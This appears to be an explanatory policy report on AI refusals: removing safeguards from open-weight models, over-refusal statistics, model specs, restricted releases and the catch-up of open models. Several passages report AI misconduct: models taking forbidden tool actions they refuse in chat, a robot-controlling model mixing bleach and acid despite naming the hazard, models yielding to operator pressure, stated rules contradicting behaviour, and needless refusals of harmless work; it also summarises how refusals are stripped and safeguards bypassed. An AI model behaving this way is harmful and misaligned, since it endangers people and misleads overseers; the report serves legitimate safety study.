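Programmers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before automation multiplied the supply of stripped models, and it coincided with easier ways of installing them. If easier installation explains the growth, many people had ignored stripped models until using one became simple, which supports the view that even modest inconvenience deters some misuse.

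Some businesses charge for access to uncensored models. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web-based AI applications and found 52 that ran on such models, often in breach of the models' licences. One of the services they describe reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

The evidence of serious harm is strongest for images. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) state in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. For text models, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended a tool for removing refusals to a user who wanted AI help with scam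 calls. These cases show that criminals and extremists are interested in such models, but they don't establish whether one has enabled an attack that would otherwise have failed.

The harm a model can do once its refusals are removed is limited by its abilities. About 41 per cent of the entries in the 10a Labs study had between three and eight billion parameters. Models of that size suit laptops but are much weaker than the best hosted models. But people now remove refusals from far larger models too, and leading open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year.

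Z.AI released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in stages. Stokel-Walker describes tests by Anthropic in September 2026 in which the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. The staged release may have given defenders time to prepare, but it didn't stop the researchers from removing the model's refusals.

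### The argument over uncensored models

Many people have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Researchers can study what refusals do by comparing a model with and without them. Security testers have to write attacks to find weaknesses, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Writers of crime or erotic fiction also run into refusals meant to stop people from doing what the characters do. 10a Labs found 92 applications for adult role-play or storytelling.

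Hugging Face ran into the security problem in July 2026, during the breach that later led OpenAI to tighten its safety rules. Its staff wanted a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, including real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

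The episode is a good argument for defenders to have a capable open-weight model ready, as Hugging Face recommended. It is a weaker argument for removing a model's refusals, because the company did not describe its copy of GLM-5.2 as altered. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Other supporters object to the refusals on principle. The developer of one tool for removing refusals complained to NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable. The developer argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. On this view, a model is a tool like a search engine, and some criminals will inevitably use it.

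The comparison with a search engine has limits, because a model can also encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, warned that some stripped models respond enthusiastically to a plan to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. The complaint about a few companies' moral choices is strongest where reasonable people disagree, such as over sex in fiction, and much weaker for bomb-making. But stripping out all of a model's refusals removes the widely accepted ones along with the contested ones.

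Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone creates an additional risk. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of Stokel-Walker's article, reports that Woodward also considers unrestricted models useful to security professionals. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and stresses that nobody controls a model after its release. A researcher whose work stripping partly builds on would prefer that people could customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

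That middle course would suit many of the legitimate uses. A novelist doesn't need working malware, and a security tester doesn't need help with a biological weapon. It would not suit a researcher who wants to study complete removal, but that researcher can remove a model's refusals privately without publishing the result. Public distribution most helps people who lack the skill or patience to remove refusals themselves, including both harmless hobbyists and impulsive misusers.

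### What hosting platforms allow

Hugging Face revised its content policy in 2023, the year after the GPT-4chan affair. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it made consent a core value and promised to intervene in conflicts between users and uploaders only when necessary, but didn't mention models whose refusals had been removed. The current version is dated April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page that tracks the terms, quotes a requirement that uploaders minimise the risk of anyone using their content to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can delete content and suspend accounts.

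The policy also prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Whether this covers a model with its safeguards removed depends largely on the word "designed". Such a model may write malware, but that doesn't prove that the uploader altered it for that purpose.

Hugging Face has been inconsistent in removing these models. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. In November Stokel-Walker found other models with their refusals removed by the same uploader still on the site, including another GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. A different uploader's version of GLM-5.3 was also available, although that uploader advertised it for offensive hacking and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't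 answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

One possible explanation is that Hugging Face waits for complaints. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the company did not proactively restrict uncensored models and intervened only when users reported them. Under this approach, a reported model may be removed while similar ones stay up. Even complaints don't always lead to quick removal. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that models of real people were still online more than a week after 404 Media's article about them.

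Hugging Face could do more about tools that run on its own site, because it can check the pictures they produce, which it can't do once a model has been downloaded. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a study by AI Forensics, a European watchdog, in which seven of the nine top image tools undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger sample, since one tool in nine would be 11 per cent. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission and French authorities.

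GitHub, which hosts many of the applications, deliberately allows material that is useful for research into malware and security flaws, even if criminals could use it too. It says it may restrict such material in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

Stricter rules at Hugging Face would drive some models without refusals to other sites, but fewer casual users would follow them. The developer who spoke to NPR is already preparing for such a move. Hugging Face may also become more cautious after its purchase by Nvidia, which has more to lose from a scandal than an independent start-up does.

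### Making a default survive release

The most useful protections for a released model are those that still work after someone removes its refusals. The leading candidate is filtering the training data, so that even if the model tries to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it lacks the information to do so.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered material related to biological threats, then tried to teach the models that material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), far more than earlier defences had withstood. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks, but they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

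Bengio and colleagues describe two further limits of filtering training data. Developers can't be sure of finding every harmful document in such large collections, and some dangerous knowledge is also valuable. A model that is good at programming can help with hacking, for example, so a developer can't remove its hacking ability without making it worse at programming. Filtering is therefore much better suited to preventing help with biological weapons than with cyberattacks, and some uploaders now advertise models with their refusals removed for use in cyberattacks.

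Another approach, called unlearning, removes a dangerous ability after training. It is cheaper than training a new model, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can restore the ability. They found a similar weakness in methods that suppress a harmful concept inside the model.

Developers can also train a model to resist alteration by simulating attempts to undo its safeguards and adjusting the weights so that those attempts make little progress. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported that safeguards made this way survived hundreds of steps of training meant to remove them. Qi and colleagues (2024) then showed that small changes to the attack could defeat them, and warned that such tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. An attacker can keep trying new methods on a downloaded copy, and the developer can't update that copy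 in response. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged the technical protections for open-weight models immature overall.

### What developers do before release

In mid-2025, open-weight developers had no common standard for deciding whether a model was safe to release, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Meta had released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework. Anthropic had warned that Claude Opus 4, a closed model, might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons. DeepSeek released the weights of an updated R1 that outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks, though nobody had shown that it posed the same weapons risk.

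OpenAI was more careful with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It delayed the release over safety concerns and removed some material on chemical and biological weapons from the training data. It also trained versions of the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a skilled attacker could achieve. OpenAI released the weights in August 2025 after concluding that even these versions fell short of its threshold for high capability.

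That test is more informative than measuring how often the original model refuses, because it assumes that someone will remove the refusals. *Beyond the Binary* suggested that OpenAI's decision might set a precedent. Z.AI was also cautious with GLM-5.3 a year later, but it staged the release instead.

A developer whose model fails such a test can withhold the weights or train a new model without the dangerous material. Either way, the developer loses users or money, and the public is protected only until another developer releases a comparable model without running the test.

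## How refusals in chat assistants have changed under competition

A company can change what an assistant on its own servers refuses at any time, but not what a model refuses once people have downloaded it. ChatGPT's refusals have changed several times since 2022. In 2023 some followers' assistants refused far more than OpenAI's did, and most large developers have since tried to make their assistants refuse less.

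### Refusals of harmless requests

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT. When a user asked where to buy a can of Coke, the largest chat version of Llama 2 called the request harmful and illegal, apparently because "coke" can also mean cocaine. It also refused to advise someone on beating their wife at checkers. Users had similar complaints about Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released that November. It would not explain how to "kill" a process, the ordinary term for stopping a computer program.

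Researchers call the refusal of safe prompts over-refusal. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Some use figures of speech, some concern violence in video games, and some ask for private details about fictional characters. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

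In *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models*, Ray and Bhalani (2024) gave the safe prompts to four models and labelled the answers by hand. Llama 2 fully or partly refused 59.6 per cent of the prompts, Google's Gemma 17.6 per cent, Microsoft's Phi-3 13.2 per cent and Cohere's Command R+ 10.8 per cent. The other three models were newer than Llama 2, so the gap reflects change over time as well as differences between companies. Ray and Bhalani had also planned to test GPT-4 and a Mistral model, but replaced them because the developers had already corrected the problem.

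Over-refusal is partly a side effect of training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes it as over-optimisation, because the scores used in training only approximate what people prefer. If those scores penalise harmful answers more reliably than needless refusals, a heavily trained assistant may refuse any request that contains the word "kill".

The early refusals in Claude and Llama 2 probably did not carry over from ChatGPT. Anthropic had published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Meta released Llama 2 six weeks after two senators compared LLaMA unfavourably with ChatGPT, but it had been training the model since January 2023. Both companies soon tried to reduce unnecessary refusals. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that its earlier models had often refused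 unnecessarily, and Meta reported a month later that Llama 3 made far fewer false refusals.

### Better-aimed and weaker refusals

A falling refusal rate may mean that an assistant has become better at recognising harmless requests, or that it now refuses fewer harmful ones. In this invented example, three assistants receive the same 1,000 requests, 900 harmless and 100 harmful.

| Assistant | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
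|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 90 | 27.0% |
| Better-aimed successor | 45 | 90 | 13.5% |
| Weaker successor | 90 | 45 | 13.5% |

Both successors halve the refusal rate, but the weaker one helps with 55 harmful requests instead of 10. A company that looks only at how many users leave after a refusal has about equal reason to release either one.

OpenAI has also made refusals harder to count. Starting with GPT-5 in August 2025, it has trained models to give "safe completions", which help as far as possible but leave out dangerous details. Someone who asks about a poison might learn its symptoms but not the fatal dose. One test could count that answer as a refusal and another as compliance, although it withholds the same details either way.

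### OpenAI's Model Spec

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It set three broad objectives: to assist users, benefit humanity and reflect well on OpenAI. The third openly made protecting the company's reputation one of its reasons for refusing requests. Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that if this objective was really a veto on embarrassing behaviour, the company should say so.

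The February 2025 version of the Model Spec gave more weight to what OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) calls intellectual freedom. It encouraged thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions, on the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", but still forbade detailed instructions for building a bomb. As written, the change mostly makes refusals better targeted, because discussing a controversial idea rarely gives anyone a dangerous ability.

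OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October that year, sorts instructions into five levels according to who can override them.

| Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, short of OpenAI rewriting the rules |
| System | OpenAI, for example according to a user's age |
| Developer | A business that builds an application on the model |
| User | The business or its users, if they ask explicitly |
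| Guideline | The business or its users, even without asking explicitly |

OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, where a user can override them implicitly, and keeps the root level mainly for serious harm and illegality. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI also gives its business customers wide latitude, trusting that those imposing "overly restrictive rules on end users will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI is under the same competitive pressure.

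Written rules and actual products can diverge widely, as they have on sexual content. The first Spec barred erotica, though OpenAI said it was exploring whether to allow it for adults. In February 2025 OpenAI limited the outright ban to sexual content involving minors and allowed other explicit material only in certain contexts. Eight months later it announced that it would permit erotica for adults (Wilkins, *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*). But Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had repeatedly postponed this "adult mode" and no longer had a launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

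In August 2026, meanwhile, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with stricter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content, according to Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. The charity Common Sense Media tested it and found that some of the promised protections didn't work properly (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). OpenAI's defaults now differ by age, so a follower can't copy them without also estimating how old its users are.

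OpenAI rewrote the Spec again on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most rules remain defaults that users and businesses can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. The instruction to control the side effects of a model's actions did become weaker on paper, moving from the root level to one that users can override.

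These documents describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the models don't always follow them. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

### Grok as the less restricted assistant

xAI made weaker refusals a selling point. When it introduced Grok in November 2023, it promised a rebellious streak and answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". That claim depended on other assistants' refusals. If ChatGPT and Claude had answered the same questions, xAI would have had nothing to advertise.

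In July 2025, after xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, the assistant posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and removed the instruction. Six months later, the company again tightened a default only after a scandal, this time over fake nude images made with Grok. But xAI has also described filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, so even a developer that markets its assistant as permissive has kept some of the most widely accepted refusals.

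### Where developers agree

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) is the best recent comparison of chat refusals, although the four models it covers are no longer current. They are OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Meta's Llama 3.3. Mittal gave each model 11,874 prompts from three tests. SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests in 45 categories, along with reworded versions of them, while XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused.

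| Prompts | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, 450 harmful requests | 67% | 94% | 66% | 56% |
| SORRY-Bench, 9,000 reworded versions | 23% | 75% | 14% | 19% |
| XSTest, 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts | 41% | 76% | 38% | 36% |
| OR-Bench, 1,974 prompts | 48% | 100% | 87% | 30% |

A model that refused all 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest and none of the safe ones would have a refusal rate of 44 per cent. Three of the models came close to that figure, though they may not have refused the right prompts. Even if o4-mini refused every unsafe prompt, it must also have refused about 57 per cent of the safe ones.

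OR-Bench's hard set has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound toxic, so the other 655 prompts Mittal used were probably the genuinely toxic ones from the same test. If so, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused at least four-fifths of the harmless prompts and Llama 3.3 fewer than half. The two models were only 10 percentage points apart on SORRY-Bench's plain harmful requests, so they differed more in how often they refused harmless prompts than harmful ones.

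Some of these figures may be inflated because Mittal counted any reply shorter than 30 characters as a refusal, which could include failed replies. o4-mini's 100 per cent looks suspicious. The fall in refusals of reworded requests may also be exaggerated, because SORRY-Bench's variations include translations, but Mittal's program looked for English phrases such as "I cannot". DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models in the comparison, judged the unclear cases.

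GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused almost the same share of plain harmful requests, while the two OpenAI models differed by 27 percentage points. OpenAI therefore had no single refusal standard for a rival to copy.

Mittal also prompted the models to describe their rules for each of the 45 categories and sorted the answers by type, such as absolute refusal or refusal with exceptions. All four gave the same type of rule for only five categories, mostly ones with broad social agreement. But the models' descriptions did not reliably match their behaviour. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it complied with them.

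SORRY-Bench (Xie et al.) had earlier compared dozens of models by what they actually refused. Most refused requests about crimes against children, sexual crimes and harassment, but few refused to give legal advice. OpenAI's absolute prohibitions likewise cover child abuse, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Agreement on such obvious refusals is weak evidence that defaults carried over from the first release, as is agreement on the most common bans in usage policies. Defaults vary much more where companies have more choice, as with erotica, professional advice and political opinions.

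### Political refusals in Chinese models

The law requires Chinese assistants to refuse some political questions, but regulatory guidance from February 2024 also limits over-refusal. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second.

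When DeepSeek's R1 became popular abroad in January 2025, users quickly noticed that it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Some of this behaviour was in the weights, so it persisted when people ran the model outside China. A month later, the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. The default that Perplexity removed was the Chinese government's and not one that DeepSeek had taken from ChatGPT.

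Companies sometimes make their assistants refuse political questions even when no law requires it. In 2024 Google made its assistant Gemini decline most questions about elections, but its main American competitors did not adopt the same broad restriction. Google's choice did much less to create a common default than a rule that every Chinese developer had to follow.

### Refusals when a model can act

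Most refusal tests cover only text, but many assistants can now send money, change records or control machines. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested in *Behavior Beyond Text* whether refusals in chat extend to such actions. They gave five open-weight models matching requests, in ordinary chat and with access to simulated tools for finance, healthcare, education or law. A program checked the models' actions against 20 forbidden ones, such as entering "skip_approval" where a transaction needs an approval number.

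With ordinary tool prompts, between 10 and 52 per cent of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to a forbidden action. Adding safety reminders reduced the figure for every model but didn't eliminate the problem. For Gemma 3 it fell from 25 to 3 per cent, and for Qwen3 from 63 to 39. The tool prompts named specific tools, so some of the difference between chat and tool use may come from the wording. Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar gap earlier in 2026.

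*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) extended the comparison to robots and included leading closed models. Each of its eleven tasks paired an innocent instruction with a hidden hazard. In one, a person asks the robot to empty a beaker into the waste, but the beaker holds bleach and the waste contains acid. In another, the only free place to put a knife is a child's toy box. Alt gave six models the same information in several formats, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to direct control of a simulated robot arm. If a model declined, a scripted operator urged it to comply up to three times.

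| Model | Unsafe actions, from chat to robot control | Harmless tasks left undone during robot control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 2% to 80% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 12% to 80% | 9–12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 42% to 90% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 11–31%, with no clear trend | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 10% or less throughout | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 10% or less throughout | 28% |

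DeepSeek's model was about as safe as OpenAI's in chat, but less safe when it controlled the robot. Failure to recognise the hazard explains little of this difference, since across all models and formats, the model had pointed out the hazard before 73 per cent of unsafe outcomes. In one case, DeepSeek's model noted that mixing two liquids would release chlorine gas, mixed them anyway and mentioned the gas in its report.

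The closed models had different weaknesses. When controlling the robot, Claude Fable 5.2 almost never carried out a dangerous instruction immediately, but it did so in about a quarter of attempts after the operator pressed it with reassurances that contained no new information about the hazard. OpenAI's models never gave in, but they also stopped to ask about disposing of harmless liquids. When there was a safe way to finish a dangerous task, they took it in only 16 per cent of robot-control attempts, compared with 53 per cent for Claude. Over-refusal has thus reappeared in robotics after years of work to reduce it in chat.

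The study used only eleven tasks and one simulated arm, so its results for individual models are tentative. All the open models were Chinese and all the closed ones American, so the study can't show that openness caused the difference. Alt suggests that developers' safety training may cover conversations much better than physical control. A follower trained this way could match the first deployer's refusals in chat, where customers and journalists usually look for them, and still have a much more dangerous robot.

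### Published rules that others can copy

Companies can also copy the practice of publishing rules for a model's behaviour. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a list of principles used in its training, in May 2023, a year before OpenAI published its first Model Spec. Anthropic acknowledged borrowing from Google DeepMind's rules for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow and from Apple's terms of service, which is direct evidence of copying.

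OpenAI put the Model Spec in the public domain in February 2025 so that other developers could use and adapt it. Anthropic did the same with a much longer constitution in January 2026.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal reported that the draft puts human control above capability, requires models to accept being shut down, and instructs them to fail at a task rather than evade a rule. Microsoft had not yet used it in training. Three large developers now publish this kind of document, but that does not show that Microsoft took its rules from OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies that sell powerful agents have their own reasons to want control over them.

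Observers disagree about whether OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution are becoming more alike. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on Reuters, presented OpenAI's October revision as an echo of Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz thought the contrast had, if anything, widened. The Model Spec still consists mainly of rules for action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. Mowshowitz's more detailed comparison suggests that companies have copied the practice of publishing rules more than the rules themselves.

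### How followers have influenced OpenAI

Anthropic, a follower, may have changed OpenAI's practice on publishing rules by releasing its constitution, although OpenAI hasn't credited it. There is weaker evidence that permissive rivals made ChatGPT refuse less. OpenAI attributed the February 2025 revision of its rules to outside feedback and its own research. Competition from Grok could have encouraged the change, since xAI had by then been advertising fewer refusals for over a year. But conservatives who accused chatbots of political bias had also just gained power in Washington, and that could have encouraged it too.

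Erotica is a better test because xAI moved first. It launched a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025, and OpenAI announced plans for adult content three months later. OpenAI had been considering such content since May 2024, but the timing suggests that competition may have hastened the announcement. More than a year after xAI's launch, OpenAI still hadn't released an adult mode. It had made adult content conditional on checking users' ages, and a more permissive rival was evidently not enough to make it drop that safeguard.

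## Restricted first access and how long it lasts

A refusal blocks one request at a time. A developer worried about everything a new model can do may instead give only a few selected users access at first. The restriction protects the public only until a follower offers a comparable model, so much of its value depends on what the selected users do in the meantime.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text plausibly, but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it for spam, fake reviews and other malicious text. A few press outlets could try the full model, while the public could download only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI released the larger ones in stages, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

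By then, two graduate students had already reproduced it. In August they published OpenGPT-2, a copy of the full model that cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI had withheld the weights but described its methods, which was enough for a small team to repeat the work. In September Salesforce, a business software company, released a slightly larger language model called CTRL in full. OpenAI's lead had lasted about six months, and these other developers had not followed its example of withholding the weights.

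Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also worked at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do the harm OpenAI described. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, which is consistent with the critics' view, although nobody knew this in February.

OpenAI became stricter with its next model, GPT-3. It never released the weights and instead let approved customers use the model on its servers. The leak of LLaMA later showed the advantage of this approach.

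### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that attack through those flaws. Anthropic did not put the model on sale. Its reason, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, was that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at this work. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted defenders to find and repair flaws first.

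The first users of Mythos Preview belonged to a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. They were eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model for defensive work at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

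Anthropic restricted access to the model but, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), published a 244-page model card, the company's first for a model it wasn't selling. The card showed rivals and governments what had become possible, which may have helped them prepare but also gave other developers a target.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them for the damage an attack on their software could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group had largely lacked.

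General access was to wait for safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse without blocking legitimate security work. Anthropic said on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them. Yet a related model, Claude Fable 5, became public only a week later, according to the day counts in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), so the public had waited nine weeks for a model of the same family. The US government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5. A successor, Fable 5.1, was publicly available by September.

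### What other developers did

OpenAI also vets people who want its strongest models for security work. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't have taken the basic idea from Project Glasswing. It has since launched Daybreak, its own project for defenders, and a specialised model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just made this model more permissive and more capable, and that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Vetting users may have let OpenAI relax the model's refusals, since it had some idea of who was asking.

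Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Google knew Anthropic's approach well because it had been a Glasswing partner since April. But software companies often let partners test a product for a couple of weeks before release, so the sequence alone doesn't show that Google was copying a safety measure.

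Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is a clearer response to Anthropic. On 14 August, the Chinese company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai objected to how Anthropic had restricted Mythos. Baptista and Chen, reporting on the launch, write that Z.ai wanted advanced defensive tools to reach smaller security teams and open-source programmers, not just a few companies with closed models.

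| Model | Who had it first | When access widened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (February 2019) | A few press outlets, through an interface | Weights released after almost nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 50 organisations | About 150 more invited after eight weeks; a related model became public a week later |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Selected security partners | Weights released after two weeks |
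| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Google's partners | Public after 13 days |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) points out that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. That restriction is ongoing, whereas Z.ai gave defenders a fortnight's head start and then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Z.ai kept the idea that defenders should go first, but for such a short time that this is at best a weakened default.

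The other protections that Z.ai described also held up poorly. The company said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards on Anthropic's behalf and got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in the result, but regardless of these tests, anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

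### How far behind the followers are

Raschka, who writes about how language models work, measured the general lag on an index of test scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each important open-weight model, Raschka calculated the lag at release, which is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

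The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on this index. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Fable 5.2, then the best closed model, scored 368.

The lag is longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models using an Epoch AI index that combines cybersecurity test results. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, with 160 points. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and in April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 162 and Mythos Preview 165. GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest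 on only a few tests.

The estimates of three months and six to seven months differ partly because they measure the lag from different dates. Epoch AI counted back from October, but Z.ai had released the weights by the end of August. Counting back from then, the same scores give a lag of four to six months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a lag close to that, four to seven months, for two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

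The measured lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only those the public can use, whereas Epoch AI's comparison includes Mythos Preview. Suppose a closed model available only to partners reaches a certain score in April, a public closed model matches it in June, and an open-weight model matches it in August. Raschka's method gives a lag of two months. But the partners had a four-month head start over users of open-weight models, and that is the relevant figure for judging a restricted release. Neither figure includes the time the developer spent testing the model before telling anyone about it.

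The measured lag can also depend on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and private questions are harder to prepare for. If the weaker followers train on published questions more, public benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is.

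The lag in general ability doesn't seem to be shrinking steadily. Epoch AI put it at an average of three months in October 2025. Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) found a slightly longer average for the year so far. A company planning a restricted release therefore can't rely on one standard figure and should leave a margin in case a follower arrives early.

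That happened with Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later, and Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that such models had arrived. GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Both can be right, because an attacker only needs a model that can write a working exploit without expert help, even if it isn't the best one.

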